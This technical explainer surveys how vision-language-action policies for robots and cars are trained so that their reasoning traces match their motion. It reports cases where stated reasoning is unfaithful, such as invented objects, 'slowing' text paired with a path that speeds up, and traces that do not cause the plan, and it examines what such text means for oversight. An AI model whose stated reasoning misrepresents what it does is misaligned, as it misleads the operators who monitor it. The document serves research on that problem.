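# Training vision-language-action policies for consistency between reasoning and action

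## Reasoning robot policies and three meanings of consistency

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs the motion of a robot or vehicle. In robotics, a "policy" is anything that maps what a machine observes to what it does next. In most VLA policies, a vision-language model already trained on large amounts of text and pictures encodes the images and instruction, and a second network turns that encoding into movement. Engineers train the whole policy on demonstrations, which are recordings of people driving the vehicle or operating the robot.

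Such a policy does not have to produce any text. *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) connects a vision-language model with 552 billion parameters to an action network that takes the model's internal features as input, so the language model generates no text. The policy succeeded in 96.1% of trials on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks.

Other policies first generate a reasoning trace, a short passage that describes the scene, the intended action or both. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a policy that can turn an instruction to sort clothes by colour into a small step, such as moving the gripper left towards the clothes, and then turn that step into motion. The team found that the robot got further through multi-step tasks when the policy generated a trace first. They attribute this to two easy translations being more robust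 than one hard one. They also expect the trace to improve safety, because an operator who reads it can anticipate the next movement. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a report on a driving policy, adds that developers can reward the text in training and use it for cross-checks while the car is moving. The expected safety gain and the cross-checks both depend on the text being related to the motion.

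### Two outputs from one observation

Let *o* stand for everything the policy observes (images, instruction, recent speed), *z* for the reasoning trace and *a* for the motion. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, write a reasoning policy as

π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) · π(a | z, o)

The probability of getting this trace together with this motion is the probability of the trace given the observation, times the probability of the motion given both the trace and the observation. Because the part of the policy that produces the motion receives the images as well as the text, it can learn to use the text heavily, slightly or not at all.

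In the last case, if the text has no influence on the action, π(a | z, o) equals π(a | o), and the policy amounts to two programs with the same camera feed. When a cyclist is in the lane ahead, one program generates "slowing for the cyclist" and the other brakes, each because the cyclist is visible. Their outputs can match in many scenes without either affecting the other.

Builders still have a good reason to keep the second *o*. Planning a path requires the distance to the cyclist, the width of the lane and the curve of the road, and "slowing for the cyclist" includes none of these.

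The motion *a* is usually an action chunk, a series of future actions that the policy predicts from a single observation. On LIBERO, the policy of Yu and colleagues predicts 16 steps, executes eight and then predicts again. *Alpamayo-R1* describes a path of 64 points, a tenth of a second apart, so a trace accompanies a few seconds of driving.

In many VLA policies, a separate network called the action expert produces the chunk. It starts from random numbers and refines them over a few steps into smooth motion, conditioned on the language model's internal state. *VLAFlow* (2026) describes the expert as reusing representations that the language model has already computed, rather than processing the images again. In the Alpamayo design, those representations cover the images, the car's recent movement and the reasoning text. The reasoning text that a passenger might read is therefore only one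 of many inputs, and the architecture does not fix how much it influences the motion.

### How developers train and score the two outputs

Training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate labelled examples, in this case demonstrations paired with reasoning text. Joint supervision trains the model on both the text and the recorded motion from the same examples. Developers can add a consistency loss, which penalises motion that ignores or contradicts the text.

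Comparing a sentence with a path requires a shared vocabulary, which meta-actions provide. These are coarse labels, such as "decelerate" or "keep lane", that software can compute from a trajectory or extract from the text. *Alpamayo-R1* lists seven labels for speed, from strong braking to strong acceleration, and seven for steering.

After SFT many developers turn to reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own outputs and a score decides which of them become more likely. The common method here is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples several outputs for one input, scores each and subtracts the group's average. The difference is the output's advantage: training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. A consistency reward is a score for agreement between the generated trace and the generated motion. Suppose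 a policy approaches the cyclist, GRPO draws four samples, and the reward is 1 when the meta-action in the text matches the one in the path:

| Generated text | Generated motion | Reward | Advantage (reward minus mean of 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist ahead, slowing | Brakes | 1 | +0.5 |
| Cyclist ahead, slowing | Keeps speed | 0 | −0.5 |
| Road clear, keeping speed | Keeps speed | 1 | +0.5 |
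| Road clear, keeping speed | Brakes | 0 | −0.5 |

The consistency reward is the same for a false statement with a dangerous motion as for a true statement with a safe one, so developers combine it with other rewards. If braking, as the human driver did, adds a point, the four rewards become 2, 0, 1 and 1, their mean becomes 1, and only the truthful, braking sample scores above the mean.

The usual measure of closeness to the human driver is average displacement error (ADE). With *T* points on the path, *aₖ* the predicted position at point *k* and *aₖ\** the position the human driver reached,

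ADE = (1/T) · Σₖ ‖aₖ − aₖ\*‖

A path that is 1, 2 and 3 metres off at three successive points has an ADE of 2 metres. The formula does not use the text, so a policy can score well on ADE with any trace.

### Agreement, causal dependence and grounding

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* that a driving policy that presents its trace as an account of its behaviour relies on assumptions that can fail separately. It helps to distinguish three properties. Suppose the car nears the cyclist and the trace is "cyclist ahead, slowing".

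*Agreement* is an observed match between the trace and the motion: the car does slow. Anyone with a log of both can check it.

*Causal dependence* means that changing the trace while holding all else fixed changes the motion in the direction the text states. If an engineer replaced the sentence with "keeping speed", the car would slow less. Establishing this requires an edit test, which replaces the trace or alters the scene and measures how the motion changes, because observation alone cannot show it.

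*Grounding* means that the trace is true of the scene the policy observes. There is a cyclist, and the cyclist is ahead.

The second definition includes a clause about direction because text can disturb motion without guiding it. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) reports experiments that edited the reasoning traces of DeepThinkVLA, a policy for robot arms. Gripper commands differed from the original run on 18.6% to 26.7% of the edited traces, so the text had some effect. But gibberish changed the commands at a similar rate, 22.2%, and corrected reasoning did not reliably produce the corrected behaviour.

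A policy can have any one of the three properties and lack the other two. A policy with only agreement might write "parked van ahead, slowing" in its trace near the cyclist when there is no van. The car brakes, but it would have braked just as hard with any other sentence in the trace. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found something close to this in ORION, a driving policy tested in a simulator. ORION's motion matched its stated intent in 74% to 100% of the scored stretches of road. Yet in scenes with pedestrians it invented objects at a rate of 60% to 72%, and when the words of a trace that had made the car brake were shuffled into nonsense, the predicted slowdown was practically unchanged.

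Causal dependence alone is harder to picture. An example would be a car whose trace falsely says "road clear, accelerating" while the images strongly favour braking. The car would slow down despite the trace, but less than it would with a truthful one, because the trace affects the motion in the stated direction but the images affect it more. The nearest real case shows dependence with poor agreement. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted a sentence about a pedestrian into the trace of Alpamayo 1.5 on an empty road, the distance it planned to cover in two seconds fell by 0.35 metres on average, and an instruction to accelerate raised it by 0.08 metres. When it generated its own text, the same policy matched its stated intent in only 13% of scored stretches 10 to 20 metres from a stopped car in its lane. This was partly because the car braked early, and the text still called for braking when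 the car had hardly any speed left to lose.

The policy's trace is then true, but its action neither matches the trace nor depends on it. For example, the policy generates "cyclist ahead, slowing" but holds its speed, and would do so whatever text it generated. Foutter and colleagues show the mismatch, which is the dangerous part, by painting a cyclist into a driving scene. A policy they had trained only to reduce ADE produced text about the need to slow down and a path that sped up.

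The last of the three failures seems the worst for anyone relying on the text, because its sentence makes the policy look most competent. A passenger who can see the cyclist has good reason to believe the rest of the sentence.

### Functional and faithful reasoning

Foutter and colleagues distinguish *functional* reasoning, which improves a policy's task performance, from *faithful* reasoning, which reflects how the policy arrived at the action. Evidence that reasoning is functional is often offered as if it supported the claim that the reasoning is faithful.

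A higher success rate does not show that a robot policy's reasoning text contributed at run time. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on reasoning text, left the text out of some training examples, and then ran the policy without generating any text. It succeeded on 89.4% of trials on the LIBERO-90 tasks, against 90.8% for a policy that reasoned in text every time. Most of the benefit came from how learning to produce the text changed the model's internal representations. Generating the text did help on more varied tasks with a real robot, where the arm otherwise went for the wrong object or hit an obstacle more often.

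Conversely, a policy whose motion strictly followed its text would be faithful but would drive badly whenever the text was wrong.

The literature does not use "faithful" in one sense. *Do What You Say* (2025) names an "Embodied Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Gap" and defines it as a mismatch between the textual plan and the physical outcome of the actions, which is a failure of agreement. Foutter and colleagues ask for much more. In their strictest version each stage of the trace depends only on the stage before it, and the motion depends only on the last:

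π(a, z | o) = p(z₁ | o) · p(z₂ | z₁) · p(z₃ | z₂) · p(a | z₃)

Here z₁ describes the scene, z₂ justifies a manoeuvre and z₃ names it. The second *o* is gone, so the images can affect the motion only through z₃. If someone changes z₃ from "keep lane" to "turn right", the car has to turn right. They prove that a policy of this kind passes every check of consistency between its stages, given a perfect checker. The converse is false, because a policy can pass every check and still compute its motion along a path that bypasses the text. They acknowledge that this limits their own method, which rewards a policy using a learned consistency critic called Pinocchio.

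Driving policies already show high agreement between text and path, even though the path depends only weakly on the text. Manalu and colleagues examined 202 scenes in which AutoVLA, another driving policy, stated that it would go left or right, and the path matched the statement in 187. When they changed the stated decision, the path shifted on average only 0.20 metres more than it did after a paraphrase that kept the meaning. Blanking the cameras shifted it by 2.37 metres.

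An explanation can satisfy agreement, dependence and grounding and still be unfaithful. If there is a red light behind the cyclist, the light might lead the policy to generate "slowing for the cyclist", and that sentence might help to slow the car. The car slows, the sentence contributes, and the cyclist is real, but "for the cyclist" is still wrong because the car would have slowed for the light without the cyclist. Only removing the cyclist from the scene would expose the error.

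### A policy that always outputs a motion

A chatbot can refuse a request by writing "I won't help with that", but a VLA policy can't refuse through text alone. Even if it generates "not safe to proceed", its action expert will still produce an action chunk, because that is the expert's only kind of output.

In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave six trained policies an empty instruction in simulation. All six started moving in every episode, and five completed a task nobody had requested in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes. Putting "if no task is given do not move" in front of the instruction stopped none of them. Jang and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which pair every input with a demonstrated action and contain no examples of waiting.

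A robot policy can be given a way to hold still, but only as one more motion command. *HazardArena* (2026), a safety benchmark, puts refusal in a wrapper outside the policy that substitutes a zero-movement command. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains the policy itself to hold still. Before this training, policies that refrained from switching on a stove at the outset still switched it on if they took over partway through the task. Training on explicit examples of holding still at every stage cut completion of forbidden tasks after such a takeover from 99.7% to 1.3%. These experiments did not depend on reasoning traces, but a policy that writes out its reasoning first still ends by outputting a motion command.

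This sets the standard for a safety statement, meaning a sentence in the trace that reports a hazard or commits the policy to a cautious action. A safety statement is useful to the extent that a passenger, a remote operator or a monitoring program can infer from it how the car will move, preferably in time to intervene. Training can make the words "slowing for the cyclist" and actual slowing occur together more often. It could do so by making the motion depend on the words, or by teaching the policy to produce words that fit a motion it would have made anyway. The two results would look the same on ordinary roads.

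## Training words and motion together on labelled demonstrations

Demonstrations contain images and motion, but almost never explain why the person moved that way, so a developer who wants a policy to generate reasoning has to add written explanations afterwards. For datasets with millions of time steps, other AI models write most of them.

### Writing reasons for motion that has already happened

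In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this for robot arms. They started from Bridge V2, a public collection of about 60,000 demonstrations in which people steer a small arm remotely. One model described each scene, and an object detector drew boxes around the objects in it. Software then measured where the arm went over the next four time steps and chose one of 729 stock phrases, such as "move left", to describe the movement. Finally, Google's Gemini language model used the instruction, scene description and phrases to write a plan, the current subtask and a short explanation of each movement. Labelling all 2.5 million time steps took seven days.

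The policy learned to generate this text before every action, so it produced about 350 tokens (word fragments) per step instead of seven. It succeeded on 66% of trials, many of them with unfamiliar objects or instructions. OpenVLA, which used the same base model and demonstrations but no reasoning text, succeeded on 44%. The gap was wider when the camera was in an unfamiliar position, at 64% against 30%.

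The training text includes the phrase "move left" because the arm moved left in the demonstration. Gemini was given the recorded movement and then wrote a reason for it.

NVIDIA's Chain of Causation dataset, built for its Alpamayo driving policies, works on the same principle with stricter rules. *Alpamayo-R1* criticises earlier driving datasets for giving vague advice to be careful, making irrelevant remarks about sunshine, and citing causes that only appeared later in the video. To prevent the last fault, the labelling procedure splits each sample at a keyframe, usually half a second before the car changes its behaviour. The labeller first uses only the two seconds of video before the keyframe to list the objects, signals and road features that might matter. The labeller then uses the next six seconds and the recorded trajectory to identify the driver's decision from a closed list (seven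 options for speed, eight for steering), and writes a sentence connecting it to causes from the first two seconds.

Suppose the driver comes up behind a cyclist and brakes. The labeller takes the cyclist from the early video and the braking from the recorded path, then explains the braking with the label "slow down for the cyclist ahead". If the driver had swung left instead, the same two seconds of video would have led to the label "nudge left to pass the cyclist".

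The dataset has 700,000 video segments. People label or verify roughly 10% of such data, and models such as GPT-5 label the rest. A second annotator checks every human label, and auditors re-examine 10% to 20% of them. To assess the automatic labels, NVIDIA had GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about whether the decision was right, whether the causes were present, and whether they explained the decision in 2,000 samples. GPT-5's answers matched human evaluators' answers 92% of the time. By this measure, the structured traces scored 132.8% higher on cause and effect than free-form ones.

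The first figure describes the judge and the second is a relative improvement, so neither is an error rate for the labels. GPT-5 also both writes and grades the labels, so it may repeat an error when grading and fail to catch it.

Even a flawless label would record an annotator's view of the driver's reasons, because nobody asked the driver. NVIDIA's quality rules sensibly require labellers to prefer the nearest cause, so a car queuing at a red light is labelled as stopping for the stopped car in front of it. The label also cannot describe the policy's reasons for braking, because the annotator writes it before the policy has learned to brake.

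### The joint loss and its shortcut

For one example with observation *o*, trace *z* and motion *a*, the loss in joint supervision is

L = −log π(z | o) − log π(a | z, o)

The first term falls as the policy assigns a higher probability to the annotator's text, and the second falls as it assigns a higher probability to the recorded motion, given the observation and that text. *Alpamayo-R1* encodes the motion as 128 tokens, one for acceleration and one for curvature at each of the 64 points on the path, so the language model learns words and motion as one sequence. The *z* in the second term is always the annotator's text, so during this stage the policy never has to act on its own traces and the mistakes in them.

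Now suppose that every training example shows either a red light, with the text "red light, stopping" and a braking car, or a green light, with "green light, continuing" and a steady speed. One policy computes its motion from the text alone. Another computes it from the image alone and ignores the text. Both can assign probability 1 to the right words and probability 1 to the right motion, so both reach the lowest possible loss:

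−log 1 − log 1 = 0

If a red light came with the words "green light, continuing", the first policy would drive on and the second would brake. The dataset has no such example because the labeller always wrote text to fit the scene and the motion, so more data of the same kind would not help. The loss does not distinguish between the two policies, and training produces whichever is easier to learn.

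The argument holds strictly only where the observation settles the motion. In general, the most that using the text can take off the second term is

I(a; z | o) = H(a | o) − H(a | z, o)

where H is the average uncertainty about the motion, first without the text and then with it. At the red light this is zero. At an amber light where half of all drivers brake, a policy that ignores the text pays −log 0.5, or about 0.69, for the choice between braking and continuing. A policy that uses the text pays nothing, since the labeller knew the outcome and wrote it down. So labelling with hindsight does create some incentive to use the words. If such scenes make up 2% of the data, though, the average saving is about 0.014 per example.

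NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* acknowledges that joint training does not explicitly enforce a match between reasoning and trajectory, and that the model may cite causes that are not in the scene. To address this, NVIDIA adds a later stage of reinforcement learning that includes a consistency reward. However, Manalu and colleagues describe the Alpamayo-R1 model they tested as having had only supervised fine-tuning.

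### What robot policies gain from the text

If a policy can learn words and motion side by side without linking them, what does the reasoning text contribute? Chen and colleagues, whose policy did nearly as well on simulated tasks without generating its reasoning, compared several ways of using the same labels. The simulated figures below are averages over three versions of LIBERO-90, two of which move the objects or add distracting ones. The real-robot tasks come from Bridge.

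| Training | Text at run time | Success, simulated | Success, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | No | 67.4% | 50.5% |
| Reasoning and actions in separate examples | No | 69.3% | Not tested |
| Reasoning first, actions in a later stage | No | 72.8% | 69.4% |
| Reasoning before each action, omitted in some examples | No | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| Reasoning before each action | Yes | 76.6% | 77.5% |

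The policy that learned reasoning and actions from separate examples is the closest here to the shortcut. Its single network learned both skills from the same scenes, but its success rate rose by only 1.9 points. Chen and colleagues suspect that the network came to use largely separate weights for the two skills, though they did not examine the weights.

On the real robot, the policy scored 17 points higher when it generated the text than when it trained with the text but ran without it. Extra computation probably doesn't explain the gain. When Chen and colleagues gave a simulated policy 100 to 300 meaningless tokens to process before acting, it did worse than one with no reasoning. So the content of the text seems to matter on varied tasks, but a higher success rate does not show that the arm moves in the direction the text states.

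An earlier experiment by Zawalski and colleagues comes closer to showing that. On their hardest tasks, the policy succeeded 32% of the time. They then let an operator interrupt once per attempt with a remark such as "the screwdriver is in the back right corner", used ChatGPT to rewrite the trace to match, and held the new trace fixed for five steps. They report that this increased the success rate by 48%. OpenVLA improved less when it received the same kind of correction through its instruction. Corrected text could evidently steer Zawalski and colleagues' policy, in which the action tokens directly follow the words. The result may not carry over to other designs, because corrected reasoning did not reliably correct the behaviour in DeepThinkVLA, as noted earlier. Zawalski and colleagues also warn that a policy's actions could deviate from its stated plan, although in practice they often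 found a strong correlation between the two.

*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) applied the approach at a much larger scale, using 978,743 labelled trajectories, or about 2,600 hours. It first tested which kinds of text help, on a benchmark where the policy without reasoning text succeeded 19.0% of the time. Adding a description of the next movement raised the success rate by 4.1 points, and adding the path of the gripper across the image raised it by 4.8. Adding only the goal, the plan, the subtask or the reasoning lowered it slightly. Combining all the kinds of text gave the largest gain, 8.2 points.

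The most useful text was a coarse description of the motion itself, such as "move left", which fits the way Zawalski and colleagues made their labels. Explanations helped the policy only when combined with text of this kind, which is awkward for anyone who values a reasoning trace for the reasons it gives.

Generating the text also hurt performance as the dataset grew. When the researchers pre-trained a policy on four sources of labelled data and had it generate the reasoning before each action, its success rate was 2.2 to 3.6 points lower across the benchmark's five tracks than without such pre-training. They attribute the drop to noisy labels and to errors in the generated text that carry over into the action. Their final policy, ERVLA, trains on the reasoning but does not generate it when choosing actions. It succeeded on 86.9% of tasks in LIBERO-Plus, a harder variant of LIBERO, against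 70.8% for a version trained without reasoning text.

### A driving policy that plans without its reasoning

It is especially easy for a driving policy to predict motion without using the reasoning text. Over the next few seconds, a car mostly continues what it was doing, so the policy can predict much of its motion from its current speed and recent path.

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, tested how much this matters. They built DriveMind, a dataset of about 50,000 samples, from the real drives in nuPlan. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning from the true positions of objects, the state of the traffic lights and the driver's future path. They prompted it to keep a predictive tone and not to mention that it knew the future. Human reviewers rejected only two of about 5,000 samples. The text was therefore accurate and matched the motion, so the dataset is a fair test of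 what good labels can achieve.

Song and colleagues then trained versions of one model with different information removed. "Priors" here means a written summary of the car's current state, its recent path and its navigation goal. Each score is for a three-second plan, and higher is better. In the open-loop test, the software compares the plan with the recorded drive, and in the closed-loop test, the policy controls a simulated car.

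| Training | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, priors and reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Images and priors, no reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Priors only, no images or reasoning | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Images and reasoning, priors without recent path | 82.82 | 87.93 |
| Images and reasoning, no priors | 54.56 | 79.19 |

Removing the reasoning made no difference, nor did removing both the reasoning and the cameras. Removing the priors made the open-loop score much worse. A second base model gave similar results without images or reasoning. Song and colleagues hypothesize that the policy plans from the priors, and that its reasoning is a by-product of training that does not cause the plan. They call this the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis.

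The table compares separately trained models, so, as Manalu and colleagues object, it cannot show whether one fixed model's path depends on what its text says. But Song and colleagues also report an experiment on a fixed model. They replaced the decision in its generated reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene and let the policy continue. Its open-loop score went from 92.56 to 92.39. If the car had followed the substituted decision, the score should have dropped sharply. The score does not show how far each path moved or in which direction.

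The most striking failure came when Song and colleagues altered the priors by mirroring the sideways part of the car's recent path, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The policy still generated correct reasoning from the images, for example for a left turn, but then planned a path to the right. They found this contradiction in every output they inspected. The policy had been trained with GRPO after SFT, using rewards for accurate position, accurate speed and correct format, none of which depended on whether the text matched the path.

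These scores are limited evidence about reasoning in general. A blind policy scores 92.92, so few of the test's scenes require understanding the road, and reasoning has little chance to help. *Alpamayo-R1* reports gains on a longer horizon and harder scenes, measured by the lowest ADE among six sampled six-second paths. On challenging scenes, adding Chain of Causation text to trajectory training cut the error from 0.994 to 0.868 metres. On ordinary scenes the improvement was smaller, from 0.834 to 0.794 metres.

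On challenging scenes, a policy that named only its meta-actions reached 0.928, so about half of the gain did not require any explanation. The policy trained on reasoning also generated it when tested, so the comparison shows that the text helped, but not whether it helped during training, testing or both. It also doesn't show whether the car followed the text. Song and colleagues' experiment with swapped decisions is better evidence on that question, though it tested a different policy.

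### Blocking the action expert's gradient

In policies with a separate action expert, a common design choice weakens the connection further. Training adjusts each weight in a network using the gradient, which measures how a small change to that weight would alter the loss. When an action expert takes in the language model's internal state, the gradient of the motion loss would normally flow back through that state and adjust the language model too.

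Many developers block it. A new action expert starts with random weights, so its early gradients are mostly noise, and *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, notes that they can damage what the language model already knows and slow down training. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) introduced the usual remedy. The expert can still use the language model's internal state, but training treats that state as a constant. With θ for the language model's weights, φ for the expert's, *h* for the internal state and sg for the operation that stops the gradient, the loss becomes

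L = L_tokens(θ) + L_expert(φ, sg[h_θ(o, z)])

The second term has no gradient with respect to θ. Suppose the trace is "slowing for the cyclist" and the recorded driver braked, but the expert predicts a path that doesn't slow down. The resulting large loss changes the expert's weights but not the language model's, so the error affects neither the words the language model will generate next time nor its internal representations of them. If those representations are hard for the expert to use, it can rely on the image features instead.

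Developers also train the language model to predict actions as discrete tokens, so that it still learns about motion. This objective is part of the first term. According to *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026), the robot policy π0.6 can still follow language under this scheme, even though both parts train at once.

*Alpamayo-R1* uses the same arrangement. Its language model learns words and trajectory tokens as one sequence, but the car follows the expert's path instead of those tokens. The training that ties words to motion inside the language model therefore concerns a trajectory the car never executes, which matters to anyone relying on the model's text.

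Letting the gradient through would not be a simple fix. In SFT the trace comes from the annotator, so the motion loss could change how the language model encodes those words, but it would affect which words the model later generates only indirectly. ERVLA does let the gradient through, and its ablations are also mixed. Its language model has an extra branch that learns to predict actions. Without that branch, the policy scored 61.9% on LIBERO-Plus with an open gradient and 76.5% with a blocked one. With the branch and an open gradient, it scored 86.9% when the expert could not access the branch's internal states and 84.7% when it could. The researchers attribute the lower score to the expert taking a shortcut through those states. These are success rates for policies that run without text, so they do not measure agreement between words and motion. An open gradient also does not favor words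 over images, because the motion loss falls by the same amount whichever the expert uses to predict the braking.

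## Adding a loss that makes motion depend on the words

Consistency losses are meant to prevent the shortcut that joint supervision allows. Some published methods adjust only the text, and others change the data but not the loss.

### Tying an explanation to the controller's attention

In an early attempt that predates VLA policies, *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) trained two networks on dashcam video. The controller predicts the car's acceleration and change of course, and the explainer generates a sentence such as "the car slows down because the light is red". Paid annotators wrote the explainer's training labels by watching the videos and describing each action as a driving instructor would.

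Both networks use attention, a set of weights that add up to 1 and determine how much each part of the input contributes to a computation. Here the parts are 240 regions of the video frame. With *αᵢ* for the controller's weight on region *i* and *βᵢ* for the explainer's, the extra loss on each frame is

L_att = λ · Σᵢ αᵢ · (log αᵢ − log βᵢ)

The loss is zero when the two sets of weights are the same, and large when the explainer gives little weight to a region that the controller weights heavily. For example, if the controller puts 0.9 of its weight on a cyclist and 0.1 on the rest of the road, while the explainer puts 0.5 on each, then with λ = 1 the loss is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Training lowers it by shifting the explainer's attention towards the cyclist.

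In one clip, the controller attended to the vehicle in front. Explainers tied to its attention generated "because the car in front is moving slowly", while an explainer without the tie generated "because it's turning to the right". Over 250 clips, human judges rated 66.0% of explanations correct with the loss and 64.0% without it, a difference of only five clips. A stricter version, which forced the explainer to use the controller's own attention weights, scored 62.4%.

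This loss could not make the motion depend on the words, because Kim and colleagues trained the controller first, froze it, and then fed its outputs to the explainer. At best, the loss makes the text a more accurate account of what the controller used. Even that is uncertain because, as they note, a region with a high attention weight may have no effect on the output.

### Several instructions for one scene

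*SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes the data instead. Its driving policy has to follow instructions, but the researchers noticed that instructions written to fit recorded drives allow the same shortcut. So they generated several futures for the same moment in CARLA, a driving simulator. Their software replays the other vehicles' movements unchanged and computes where the car would go if it slowed down, changed lane or steered at a traffic cone. It then pairs each path with a matching instruction. They call this Action Dreaming because the car never executes the paths, some of which end in a collision.

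Suppose one image appears twice in the training data, once with "slow down" and a speed of 4 metres per second, and once with "speed up" and a speed of 12. A policy that ignores the text must predict the same speed for both, so its two errors add up to 8 for any prediction between 4 and 12. Using the text can bring both errors to zero. Because the two futures are equally common, the text reduces the error on every such example as much as it did in the earlier amber-light scenes, which were rare.

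With half of its training samples drawn from these simulated paths, SimLingo followed 73.0% of test instructions. A version trained only on the simulator's own navigation commands averaged 24.5% across the five types of instruction (the paper's text gives 28.2%), and just 3.2% on lane changes. Because the simulator supplies a correct path for each instruction, the policy learns both that its motion should change and which way to move.

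However, the test used instructions from outside the policy, so it does not show that the path follows a sentence the policy generated itself. SimLingo also generates a commentary on what the car should do and why, and conditions its path on that text, but Renz and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement in driving as a result. *Commit2Drive* (2026) groups SimLingo with methods that encourage consistency, and notes that guarantees come mainly from rule-based controllers and safety shields outside the policy.

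A car that follows written instructions will also follow dangerous ones, so Renz and colleagues add a flag to the prompt. The policy should carry out any instruction when the flag is on, including one to hit an object, and reject unsafe instructions when it is off. The method also needs a simulator that can compute the right motion for an arbitrary instruction, which is much easier for a car on a road than for a gripper folding cloth.

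### Learning a score for matching text and motion

Contrastive learning avoids the need for alternative motions. It trains a scoring network on a batch of *N* matched pairs of text and motion, treating every other combination in the batch as a mismatch. With *sᵢⱼ* for the similarity between text *i* and motion *j*, the loss for pair *i* is

Lᵢ = −log [ exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ]

The loss falls as the true pair becomes more similar than the mismatched ones.

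*Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (Wulff, Tavella and colleagues, 2026) uses such a score to train a robot policy that pushes blocks around a table. One model generates a short step, such as "move the green circle near to the green star", and a second turns the step and the image into a trajectory. For each scene, the policy generates several pairs of step and trajectory. The scoring network ranks the pairs, and training makes the text of the best pair more likely relative to that of the worst. Training updates only the model that generates the text.

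The trajectories' mean absolute error hardly changed, going from 0.164 before this training to 0.163 after it. Word overlap with the human-written steps fell from 0.405 to 0.300 on one standard measure. A measure of similarity in meaning stayed almost level, so some of the new steps may be valid rewordings. The method was meant to make the steps match the trajectories, but none of these figures measures that.

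The scoring network may also have a shortcut. It compares the text with both the image and the motion, so it can often pick out the right text from the image alone. Wulff and colleagues repeated the training with SigLIP 2, an off-the-shelf model that scores text against images without motion input. The trajectory error was the same, and the word overlap was slightly higher.

Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning*, apply a contrastive score at run time instead. Their system, CoVer-VLA, rewords the user's instruction into eight versions, generates five candidate motions for each and uses the scores to choose one of the 40. On a set of simulated tasks with deliberately awkward instructions, fine-tuning the robot policy π0 on reworded instructions raised the success rate from 41.5% to 44%. Adding the scoring network to the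 fine-tuned policy raised it to 65.5%. Scoring doesn't change the policy's weights, so the policy itself depends on language no more than before. The scores compare each motion with the user's instruction rather than with the policy's reasoning trace, so the chosen motion can still contradict the trace.

### PARC's seven-field traces

In *PARC*, Puthumanaillam, Sun and colleagues (2026) aimed to make motion depend on a reasoning trace. They fine-tuned π0.5, a robot policy with a separate action expert, once on reasoning text in the style of Zawalski and colleagues and once on short subtask labels. In both cases, the action expert attended mostly to the images and very little to the text. They suspect that plans, object lists and subtasks add too little information beyond the image and instruction.

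They therefore designed a trace that connects the next movement to the change it should bring about. It has seven fields, illustrated here with wording adapted from an episode in which the robot puts a marker in a pot:

| Field | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State | Facts that matter now | The marker is standing beside an open pot |
| Cause | Why they matter | The gripper has to hold the marker before moving it |
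| Consequence | What could happen next | A sideways approach could tip it over |
| Effect | The change to bring about | A stable grasp |
| Action | The movement | Continue towards the marker |
| Avoid | Unwanted changes | Bumping the pot |
| Completion | Whether the task is finished | Incomplete |

To produce the labels, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used the wrist-camera video of each episode in DROID, a public collection of robot-arm demonstrations, to write a narrative of the episode and select the important frames. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then generated a list of checks for each frame, such as whether the gripper was open, and combined them with the narrative into a paragraph. The process covered about 74,740 of 95,658 episodes and 1.2 million frames, and required no new robot data. The checks are a model's descriptions rather than measurements. Because the narrative covers the whole episode, a frame's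 label can also reflect what happens later, as in the earlier datasets.

After training on these traces, the action expert attended substantially more to the text, especially to the phrases linking the current state, the intended effect and the action. Puthumanaillam and colleagues treat attention as a diagnostic, not as proof of causal dependence. One reason for caution is that, in their architecture, the trace's tokens themselves attend to the images, so their internal representations can contain visual information. An action expert that attends heavily to the word "marker" could be getting the marker's position from that token's representation, regardless of the rest of the sentence.

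But a more direct check showed that the new format alone did not make π0.5's predicted motion depend on the trace. When the model had trained only on true traces, its predicted motion changed little if the researchers gave it a conflicting trace for the same images.

### Deriving the counterfactual loss

To fix this, they replace the trace in about 5% of training examples with a false one, a paragraph that contradicts the demonstration. The dataset doesn't contain the correct motion for the false trace, but the recorded motion *a* is now wrong. The ordinary loss would still train the policy to produce *a*, so they exclude these examples from it.

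A replacement loss could simply reward distance from *a*. Let *d* be the mean absolute difference between the predicted motion and *a*. Adding −*d* to the loss would push the two apart, but such a term has no minimum, and the policy could keep lowering it with ever wilder movements. A margin *m* prevents this, because the penalty then applies only to predictions that are still too close:

L_cf = max(0, m − d)²

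Computing *d* requires a prediction. The action expert learns to turn random noise *ε* into motion by predicting a velocity *v*, whose correct value is *ε − a*. Subtracting the predicted velocity from the noise therefore gives an estimate of the motion in one step. With *z⁻* for the false trace, that estimate is

â = ε − v(ε, o, z⁻)

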